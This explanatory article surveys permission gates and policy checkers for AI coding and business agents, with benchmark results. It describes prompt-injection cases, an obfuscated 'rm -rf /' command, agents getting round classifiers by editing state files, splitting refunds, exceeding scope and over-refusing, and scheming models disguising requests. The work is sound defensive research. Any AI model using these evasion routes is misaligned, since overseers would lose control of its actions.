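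A judge that reads tool results also reads anything an attacker has put in them, and one that reads the agent's updates sees the agent's own account of its actions. During testing, Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands that the user had not approved. They do not say that tool results were responsible. Leaving the agent's hidden reasoning out of the judge's input removes one way the agent could persuade it, but the agent can make the same argument in its visible messages.

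Google's engine checks each call against the user's request and the company's rules. The call must pass both checks, though an administrator can turn off the first. The first check works best when the request is precise. In Google Cloud's simplest example, a user asks for a summary of a calendar and the agent proposes to send an email, an obvious mismatch. The case of the claims handler who asked only for a draft of the letter to Ms Ortega would be similar. In a harder example, a user tells the agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can", and an email then arrives with instructions to forward all incoming mail to a stranger. The engine should reject the forwarding, but the request is so loose that the judge has to infer most of what it means.

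Withholding tool results from the judge is much harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. The proposed action may be only a click at a certain position, which the judge can't interpret without seeing the screen. In one *OSGuard* task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also holds records of visits to other sites. A click on "delete" might remove only the YouTube entries or all of them, and the judge needs the screen to tell which. But the screen may show an attacker's web page, so this judge must read the kind of material that Anthropic keeps away from its classifier. Like Anthropic, *OSGuard* still withholds the proposing model's own account of its purpose, because a judge should rely on what the user asked for.

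### A request to clean up old branches

A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. A developer usually has local branches on their own computer, and the team has remote branches on a shared server. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Under the current rules, the deletion would go through auto mode roughly as follows:

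1. Claude Code looks for a rule that settles the matter. Suppose the user has written none that covers the command. The deletion isn't a read-only action or a file edit in the project folder, so it goes to the classifier.
2. The classifier receives the user's message and the delete command. It does not receive the list of branches, which was the result of a tool call, or any assurance from the agent that the branches are out of date.
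3. The fast stage sees a deletion on a shared server and, since its instructions favour blocking, flags it.
4. The reasoning stage works out what the command would do. Git, the version-control program, deletes a remote branch with a form of its `push` command, and auto mode normally lets an agent push to the project's branches. The classifier must look past the name of the command to its effect, which is to remove the branches for everyone.
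5. No hard denial applies, since nothing leaves the trusted environment. A soft denial does, most likely the one against deleting a lasting resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name.
6. The exception for ordinary pushes should not cover a deletion, so the block depends on the user's intent. The user asked for a clean-up but did not mention the server or name any branches. The agent chose both, so the classifier blocks the command.

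One reason Anthropic gives for the block is that the user may have meant only the local branches. If the user had written "delete the remote branches `old-login` and `old-search`", the same command for those two branches should pass.

In Codex, the deletion would normally need network access, which the default sandbox does not allow, so the request would go to the reviewer. The reviewer could read the list of branches and perhaps look up when each one last changed, which would help it decide whether they were old. But it could tell whether the user wanted them deleted from the shared server only from the user's words, which both judges already have.

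### Fixed rules with a model in reserve

A semantic gate can also use a model only as a last resort. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) makes most of its decisions with fixed rules. It first rewrites a shell command into plainer versions without running it. For example, `r=rm; $r -rf /` hides the delete command `rm` in a variable, and rewriting it reveals that it would erase everything on the computer. AgentTrust checks every version and keeps the most severe result, so the rewriting cannot conceal a danger.

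The software then compares the action with 42 risk patterns and 170 rules. It also looks for seven dangerous sequences in a session whose steps may look harmless alone, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and sending it to a website. The verdict is allow, warn, block or review. A warning lets the action run, while a review passes it to a person or another policy.

If the operator has turned the option on, AgentTrust can call a language model when the rules return a review, or a warning without a dangerous sequence. The model rates the action on five points: the data it might expose, its effect on the system, the risk to passwords and other credentials, how far it goes beyond the task, and how easily someone could reverse it. AgentTrust keeps the more severe of the two results, so the model can make a verdict stricter but not more lenient. Auto mode's reasoning stage, by contrast,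 is meant to overturn false alarms.

The arrangement is predictable and takes little compute, but the model judges only the actions that the rules pass on to it. An action that matches no rule or pattern is allowed by default. One of Yang's examples is a command that uploads a stream of data to a website, which could be harmless or disastrous depending on what the stream contains. Yang calls this exactly the sort of case the model is for, yet the rules allowed it, and in Yang's procedure an allowed action never reaches the model. The model's prompt is also less guarded than auto mode's. It includes a description of the action in words, which Anthropic strips out, and it has no separate place for the user's request.

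Yang contrasts AgentTrust with Llama Guard, a family of small models that Meta trained to sort text into categories of harmful content. Llama Guard's classification of a delete command depends on the surrounding text, while AgentTrust receives a structured record of the action's type, tool and arguments. A filter for violent or hateful language would flag neither `rm -rf ./node_modules` nor `rm -rf /`. The two commands are nearly identical as text, but the first deletes a folder of packages that the developer can download again, and the second deletes the whole file system.

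## How often safety judgements are right

Published miss rates for semantic gates range from zero to 93%. Auto mode's miss rate has been measured at 5.7%, 17% and 70%, though its classifier hardly changed between measurements. Most of the spread comes from differences between the tests in where the harmful actions came from, who labelled them harmful, and whether the gate had the information needed to recognise them.

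### The developers' own figures

Anthropic tested auto mode in March 2026 on three sets of actions. It measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' sessions. To measure misses, it collected 52 overeager actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It also generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data outside, many of them disguised.

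| Part of the classifier | False blocks (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Applying the formulas for a two-stage gate to these figures gives the reasoning stage's own error rates. The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the fast stage's false alarms, but it also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the fast stage had correctly flagged.

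The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

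When users had approved a real request to act outside the sandbox, OpenAI's Codex Auto-review also approved it 99.1% of the time, according to April 2026 figures from Trębacz and colleagues. The other 0.9% are disagreements with a user but not necessarily mistakes, since people approve nearly every prompt and some of what they approve is harmful.

To measure misses, OpenAI tested the gate on synthetic cases and reported recall, the share of harmful actions blocked (100% minus the miss rate). Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It was 99.3% for three categories of prompt injection, but fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the gate allowed most of the extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers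 often agreed with that rating, so some of the misses reflect disagreement over whether the action should have been labelled harmful.

Codex had a lower miss rate (9.7%) than Claude Code (17%), but this doesn't show that Codex has the better judge. OpenAI's test cases were all synthetic, and Anthropic's own miss rate was two thirds lower on synthetic leaks than on real overeager actions.

### Tests by outside firms

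In August, Anthropic published results from two outside firms. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. Apollo shared the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

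Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the changes generalise. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection. The firm used 72 scenarios that it withheld from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

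These success rates measure the agent and its gate together, not how often the gate alone misses an attack. An attack succeeds only if the agent follows the planted instruction and the gate allows the action. With all permission checks off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The corresponding rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03%, so Auto-review prevented roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That is well below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test, though some of the harmful actions may never have reached the reviewer.

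The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, welcomed the result of zero but asked for more independent confirmation.

Auto mode also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in an Anthropic study that showed the same commands to 1,053 human testers.

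None of this covers a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" or as protection against scheming, in which a model pursues a concealed goal. A scheming model could phrase its request so that the action looks harmless.

### Requests that leave the scope open

The worst results come from tests without an attacker. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code requests with a clear goal but unclear limits. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how directly the user states the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether the target is on a development or a production system.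 They range from "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" to a remark that some stale jobs "could use attention".

Each prompt has an answer key that lists the objects the agent may change. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes. Claude Opus labelled each change by comparing it with the key. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44.

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the key (81%). The classifier never received 51 of these. When the agent could not find the usual command for a job, it often achieved the same effect by editing a project file that recorded the state of the jobs or stored objects, and auto mode lets edits inside the project folder run without review. Of the actions the classifier did receive, it missed 64 of 91 harmful ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (31.9%).

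The classifier seems to have reacted more to how risky an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. On production systems, its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It also missed narrowly targeted actions more often than sweeping ones, although the mix of tasks explains part of that difference.

Ji and colleagues say that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as `job-dev-4812-a` and `job-dev-4812-s`, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. The benchmark measures how the classifier performs on a hard kind of request, but not how common such requests are.

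### Rules that the checker never received

A November 2026 study explains much of AmPermBench's high miss rate. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. The study had four steps:

1. Each agent attempted the 128 AmPermBench tasks and 244 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo, an older public benchmark. This gave 1,116 runs. Software between each agent and its checker recorded every proposed action and verdict.
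2. The researchers labelled an action out of scope if it named any target outside the answer key. They found 143 such actions, all from AmPermBench.
3. They sent the recorded actions to the checkers again without running them, and changed one condition at a time. The conditions were a stronger model, more information about the targets, and a written statement of what the user had authorised.
4. Finally, they gave the agents the written statements and reran the 128 tasks from the beginning.

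In the original runs, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% to 37% of the authorised actions in AmPermBench. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorised ones, so its blocks were not a useful sign that an action was out of scope. Qwen Code's checker also blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones. Claude Code's checker did slightly better, blocking 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, but there were only 24 out-of-scope actions, so the difference could be due to chance.

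Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that each out-of-scope action had broken. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier tool calls. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

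Ji and colleagues described their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each prompt. This seems inconsistent with how the key handles their vaguest prompts. Those prompts omit the word "my", but the key still treats other people's jobs as forbidden, so a checker can only guess the rule.

That only partly excuses the approvals. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, and following this strictly would have blocked the deletion of the colleague's files. But it would also have blocked many deletions marked as allowed in the key, since the same vague request covers both. Without the missing rule, making the checker stricter reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong blocks.

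The written statements supplied the rule. The statement for the experiment files allows the deletion only of files in the development environment that belong to the user alex and to the login component. It does not list the files, so the checker still has to work out which ones qualify. The table compares verdicts on identical actions.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
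|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which cannot happen just by making a checker stricter or more lenient. The first column differs a little from the original runs because the checkers do not always give the same verdict on the same action. For example, Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

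Using a stronger model did not make up for leaving out the statement. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 with a stronger model, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block. The researchers also ran nine models through the same checking procedure. The best still missed 29% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of authorised ones.

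Extra information about the targets also did not reduce misses when the checker lacked the relevant rule. Learning that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help a checker that has no rule about colleagues' files. In the common procedure, the miss rate was 58% by default, 62% with the results of earlier tool calls, and 59% with those results plus each target's owner and status.

When the scope was stated in writing, the miss rate fell to 9%. It fell to 2% when the checkers also saw tool results, and to 1% when they also saw owner and status. Tool results helped most when the agent cancelled a job by its number, because the command does not show who owns the job. With the scope stated, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. The additional misses are a measurable drawback of Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from its classifier.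 The study did not measure the benefit of withholding them, because it put no injected text in the checkers' input.

Some of Codex's remaining misses occur because OpenAI lets the reviewer weigh risk against permission, while the answer key considers only permission. In one run with the scope stated, the reviewer rated the user's authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

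When the agents themselves received the statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. In this setting, telling the agent the limits helped more than any improvement to the checker.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers derived the statements from the answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. A real user's statement would have gaps, and the study did not test incomplete statements. Agents also don't reliably ask when something is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built 69 tasks from documented incidents and software behaviour, then varied how much each request left out. Five combinations of agent and model crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which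 they acted.

### Cases that text cannot decide

Even a clear request may not contain enough information for an agent to judge whether it is allowed. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) contains 142 business tasks, each set in two versions of the same company. In one task, an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy allows the payment only if someone has verified the recipient. The verification succeeded in one version and failed in the other, and the agent can find out which only by looking up the record.

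In 140 of the tasks, the request and everything else the agent initially receives are identical in both versions, down to the last character. A classifier that reads only this text and always gives the same answer to the same input must be wrong in one version of each pair. Random answers help little. If the classifier allows the action with probability p, its chance of being right in both versions is

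p × (1 − p)

which is never more than 1/4. The letter to Ms Ortega raises the same problem, since the email is identical whether or not the supervisor has signed off the refusal.

DeputyBench tests agents rather than separate gates, but the argument also applies to any gate that cannot read tool results. If an agent made the same tool calls in both versions, such a gate would have to give the same verdict in both.

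The agents did poorly even though they could look up the facts. Zhao and Lin counted a task as passed only if the agent did no harm in the unauthorised version and finished the work in the authorised one. On the 100 hardest tasks, the best of 11 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 59.8%. Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, but the two models had opposite weaknesses. Astra refused or deferred 31.8% of legitimate requests, while Neon opened confidential records before checking whether it was allowed to in 34.3% of the unauthorised cases.

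In only 9.3% of all violations did an agent that already had the evidence make the wrong decision. In another 78.3%, the agent read a record too early, though it often then correctly refused to take the final action. A gate on payments alone would miss these violations because the harm occurs when the agent opens the record. In a separate set of 12 tasks with restricted records, Zhao and Lin gave four models a checklist of what to confirm, without the answers. The models' success rates, which had ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%, rose to at least 97%.

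*SudoBench* (2026), another benchmark of paired requests, gave a similar result. Without information about authorisation, models handled both requests correctly in only 5.8% of pairs. They carried out both requests in 55.2% and neither in 34.4%.

Some models judge authorisation very well when they are given the evidence. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired each operation with evidence that permitted it and evidence that did not. A refund, for instance, might come with an active delegation of authority or one that a manager had withdrawn. Three security specialists labelled 200 such cases and agreed unanimously on 186. Of eight guardrail set-ups, two were right on all 160 test cases. The others varied widely, and Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

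Jing and colleagues also found that a fault can make a gate seem accurate. One set-up let none of the 80 forbidden operations through, but it had properly denied only 22 of them. The system blocked the other 58 by default because the software could not read the format of the model's replies. The same fault meant that only 10 of 80 permitted operations were completed. After the researchers forced the model to use a valid format, the set-up completed 71 permitted operations and still let no forbidden ones through.

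### Judging clicks on a screen

For *OSGuard*, human annotators labelled 324 on-screen actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. They used only the information that the guardrail would receive, so a guardrail could in principle get every case right.

The best guardrail, which used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gave the correct label 79.9% of the time, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5.1 and 60.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Easy cases raised Gemini's score. It was right on all 49 actions from ordinary tasks but on only half of the 58 actions from tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a similar file that the agent should leave alone. All these models are older than those in the November study.

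*OSGuard* also measures whether the guardrail makes complete tasks safer. Without it, an agent finished 28 of 45 hazardous tasks safely and 17 (37.8%) unsafely. The Gemini guardrail reduced the unsafe rate only to 33.3%. It made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that would have been safe, so the number of safe completions stayed at 28. Only three of the 45 runs changed, which is too few to measure the benefit precisely, but a large benefit would have been visible.

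### Why the figures differ

| Test | Harmful actions | Source of the labels | Could the gate have known? | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, overeager actions | Real | Employees' refusals and later flags | Usually, from the user's messages | 17% |
| Anthropic, data leaks | Synthetic | Harmful by design | Yes | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, overeager actions | Synthetic | Harmful by design | Probably | 9.7% |
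| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier saw | From constructed tasks | Answer key, applied by a model | Often not | 70.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | From constructed tasks | Answer key | Rarely: the rule was missing for 132 of 143 | 54–93% |
| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | The same actions | Answer key | Usually | 8–26% |
| Jing and colleagues | Constructed | Three specialists | Yes, the evidence was supplied | 0–90% |

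Whether checkers could tell what was authorised explains more of the spread in scores than whether the cases were real. The November study is the most direct evidence, because its checkers judged the same actions against the same labels before and after the rule was written down. Checkers cannot score well without a way to tell what was authorised, and even with one they may score poorly, as the range in the last row shows.

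The way test designers choose and label cases can also raise scores. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) evaluated 22 models built to give quick yes-or-no judgements, plus two general ones. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells such a gate. GPT-6 wrote and labelled the 2,643 test actions, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again under a written rulebook. The two sets of labels agreed 99.9% of the time. The scores exclude the labels, about 1.5% of the total, that the available evidence could not settle.

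On this cleaner material, a model called Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of hazards and interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions when it received a one-sentence definition of each rule. With added examples of what each rule did and did not cover, it caught 98.2% of hazards and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions. In the November study, too, writing down the boundary reduced both kinds of error. Beno notes that the examples stated boundaries that the labellers had used but the short definitions had left out.

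Real cases are the best guide to what a user will encounter, but they are scarce because somebody has to notice the harm before it can become a test case. Anthropic had found only 52.

### When harmful calls are rare

The earlier example of 1,000 proposed actions used invented error rates. Suppose instead that 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are dangerous, and the gate has auto mode's published rates from March:

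- Correct blocks: 10 × (1 − 0.17) = 8.3
- Dangerous calls that run: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
- Wrong blocks: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

The user sees about 48 blocks, of which 8 are correct and 40 are mistakes. In general, if b is the share of calls that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, then

Share of blocks that are correct = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, 2% of blocks are correct. That share rises to half at about 48 dangerous calls in 10,000, and to 68% at 100. Nobody has published the real proportion of dangerous calls, and it surely varies between a developer who edits a website and one who manages production servers.

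The gate in this example is still useful, since it stops eight in ten dangerous calls and interrupts one in 250 harmless ones. But the number of blocks does not show how much harm a gate has prevented. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block by auto mode, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". A classifier whose blocks were nearly all mistakes could produce the same figure.

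## Checking an action against written policy

Most of the checkers in the November study made errors because nobody had given them the rule that applied. A policy gate starts with a written rule, but it still has to decide whether a particular tool call complies. Someone can translate the rule into code in advance for ordinary software to evaluate, or a model can read the rule as written each time the agent proposes an action.

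### Rules written as code

Companies have long written rules in code for what employees and ordinary software can access. Two common languages for this are Cedar, which Amazon created, and Rego, which the program Open Policy Agent uses. Toyoda and colleagues note that agent gateways now use both.

A Cedar rule identifies a principal (whoever is acting), an action and a resource, and can add conditions. Suppose a shop lets its support agent refund up to $75 without asking anyone, but never on an order under investigation for fraud. In Cedar, with amounts in whole dollars, the policy could be:

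```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when { context.amount <= 75 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { resource.fraud_hold };
```

The `context` holds details of the request, in this case the size of the refund. In the second rule, `principal` and `resource` have no restriction, so the prohibition covers everyone and every order. Suppose the agent proposes two refunds, neither on an order with a fraud hold:

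1. A refund of $60. The principal, action and resource match the `permit` rule, and 60 is no more than 75. The `forbid` rule does not apply, so Cedar allows the call.
2. A refund of $89. The condition in the `permit` rule is false, so neither rule applies. Cedar denies the call, because it denies anything that no rule permits.

If the $60 order had a fraud hold, both rules would apply and Cedar would deny the refund, since one prohibition overrides any number of permissions. In general:

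Allow = (at least one `permit` applies) and (no `forbid` applies)

If a policy denies by default, a payment its author forgot to cover is blocked. Making prohibitions override permissions lets a company add a prohibition without first rereading every permission it has granted.

The gate can reach the wrong verdict if it receives wrong values. The tool call includes the amount but not the fraud hold, so the software around Cedar has to look up the hold in the shop's own records and should not take it from the agent. Likewise, a rule could catch the missing signature on the letter to Ms Ortega by forbidding the email unless `resource.supervisor_signed` is true, provided that the value comes from the insurer's claims system.

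### AgentSpec

Cedar's answer is always allow or deny. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language whose rules can also specify what should happen next. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, a set of predicates, which are tests that return true or false, and one or more enforcement steps. The paper's main example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

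```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a transfer to someone outside the family, the software pauses and asks the user. A rule can also stop the task, run a fixed action, or make the agent's model reconsider. Unlike Cedar, AgentSpec lets an action run if no rule applies to it.

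The language is simple because the difficult logic is in the predicates, which are ordinary Python functions. For example, someone has to write `is_to_family_member` and supply a list of family members. To catch programs that print content from untrusted websites, Wang and colleagues use one predicate that compares the web address with an approved list and another that looks for an output command in the source code. They acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate.

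Wang and colleagues tested hand-written AgentSpec rules on 750 risky requests to a coding agent, covering 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run code for 422 of the requests, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The researchers report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. That figure fits the data if one excludes two categories, totalling 58 programs, in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six to be harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the risks being tested, so the result shows that the AgentSpec language can express such rules, but it is weaker evidence of how the rules would handle a danger nobody had described.

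AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task in ten categories for an agent that controls a robotic arm. The share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. For the coding agent, whose average run lasted 25 seconds, evaluating the predicates took about 3 milliseconds.

### Progent

A company cannot write a separate policy for every request an employee might make. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a policy for each task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the call's arguments. For example, a rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. For each call, the software checks that tool's rules, starting with the prohibitions, and applies the first one that matches. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. This check doesn't use a model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

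The model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything that an attacker could have planted. As the agent learns more, the model proposes revisions, and by then it may have read a planted instruction. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

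A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other revision is an expansion and needs approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes to allow reading email and posting to Slack. This is an expansion, which someone has to approve. When the agent finds that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the model restricts messages to that name, which is a narrowing. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model follows that instruction and adds permission to send email, the solver reports another expansion. The solver can establish that permissions would grow,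 but whoever approves expansions has to tell the legitimate one from the attack.

With GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of prompt-injection tests, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests the approver accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user, so the protection came almost entirely from the policies that the model wrote. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%, and only 6% of revisions needed approval. Toyoda and colleagues know of one published test in which attackers adapted to Progent. It used a single attack template, and the defence held.

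An organisation can add its own fixed rules, which Progent applies before the task policy. A call that these rules forbid stays forbidden whatever task policy the model writes. Shi and colleagues also state that the two policies together never allow more than the organisation's policy alone, but their procedure does not guarantee this. If the organisation's rules do not cover a call, the procedure passes it to the task policy, which may allow it. An organisation that wants a firm limit therefore has to write it as an explicit prohibition.

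Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, an attacker could trick a shopping agent into preferring one product over another without the agent making any forbidden call.

### Limits that need a memory

The shop's policy denies a refund of $89 but would allow a refund of $45 followed by one of $44, since each is under the $75 limit. Even an agent with no malicious intent might try this if the denial message mentions the limit, because splitting the refund may look like a reasonable way to finish the task.

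Suppose the shop also limits refunds to $200 per customer per day. Let a be the amount of the proposed refund and T the total already refunded to that customer today. Then:

Allow if a ≤ 75 and T + a ≤ 200

The table shows four refunds of $60 to the same customer in one day.

| Refund | Verdict on the single call | Total before the refund | Verdict with the daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Allow | $0 | Allow |
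| Second | Allow | $60 | Allow |
| Third | Allow | $120 | Allow |
| Fourth | Allow | $180 | Deny, since the total would be $240 |

A check that receives one call at a time allows all $240 to be paid out. The daily limit stops the fourth refund, but it would still allow the $89 refund to be made in two parts. Preventing that requires a separate total for each order.

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, but it can apply the limit if other software keeps the total and supplies it with each request. The condition would become `context.refunded_today + context.amount <= 200`. If two refunds of $60 arrive together when the total is $120, both checks use $120 and allow the payment, which brings the total to $240. To prevent this, the gate has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. The total also has to cover every agent and session that can pay the customer, because otherwise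 a new session would start from zero. A refund whose outcome is unknown should count towards the total until someone confirms that it failed.

Some rules depend on the order of earlier events. *AgentFlow* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing such rules, which later versions of the paper call Agenra. Its flow rules check a single step, and its path rules check a sequence of steps. One path rule forbids four delegations in a row, where each agent hands the work on to another. Other path rules require an agent to anonymise personal data before sending it outside, so they depend on labels that follow the data.

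The gate keeps a trace, an ordered record of every step it has allowed. When the agent proposes an action, the gate provisionally adds it to the end of the trace, then checks whether the longer trace matches a forbidden pattern or lacks a required step. If either is true, the gate denies the action and removes it from the trace. A rule can cover the whole session or only the steps that produced the data in question.

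Other projects write such rules in different notations. *Sapien* (2026) uses an extended form of regular expressions, a notation for patterns, to describe permitted sequences of calls. Its rules can carry a value from one step to a later one, for instance to require that a payment go to an account returned by an earlier lookup. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. Its rules refer to a record of which messages, tool results and approvals influenced the proposed action.

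A record of tool calls still omits what happens inside them. If an agent runs a Python script, the script may open a network connection that does not appear in the call's arguments. *Tether* (2026) first runs each proposed action in a temporary, isolated environment, observes its requests to the operating system, and applies stateful rules to those requests. Using one policy for all its coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack of the kinds it was designed to stop, and its false-block rate was below 5%.

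AgentFlow's own results show that its performance depends heavily on the policy's permissions. On 949 AgentDojo cases, it cut successful attacks from 33.0% to zero and raised the share of real tasks completed from 46.7% to 63.3%. The researchers think some blocks kept the agent from following planted distractions. On 200 tasks from AgentDyn, a more varied benchmark, successful attacks fell from 73.5% to zero and completed tasks from 44.5% to 43.5%. The gate still blocked calls in 143 of those cases, and many of the blocks that ended a task happened because the policy lacked a permission the task needed.

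In a smaller test of the system's parts, the agent completed 3 of 12 travel tasks with flow rules, path rules and the record of where data came from. Adding task-specific permissions raised this to 11. On Agent Security Bench, none of 1,200 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 2 of the 1,200 tasks users asked for.

### Checking the policy before using it

A policy with dozens of rules can contain a gap that nobody notices by reading it. Shivakumar and colleagues use the SMT solver Z3 to search for such gaps before an agent runs. The policy's author states a property that should always hold, such as "no identity data reaches an outside recipient without permission". The software turns the policy into logical conditions and checks whether any sequence of up to ten steps could satisfy the policy and still violate the property. If one exists, the solver returns it as an example. Otherwise,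 the property holds for every sequence of up to ten steps within the solver's simplified model of the system.

Each of seven such properties took less than half a second to verify. The researchers also planted 12 plausible mistakes in their policies, such as a missing condition on personal data. The software found all 12, although a simpler check for overly broad permissions caught five of them without the solver. The gate judges each individual call without the solver, in about 6 millionths of a second.

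The proof covers only the properties someone stated. If nobody checks whether small refunds can add up to a large one, a policy that allows this will pass. A search limited to ten steps will also miss a violation that takes eleven.

*Soteria* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a plan instead of a policy. The agent's model first writes a plan for the whole task, including what to do in different circumstances. Before the first tool call, Soteria checks that every possible way of carrying out the plan complies with the rules.

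### Rules in plain English

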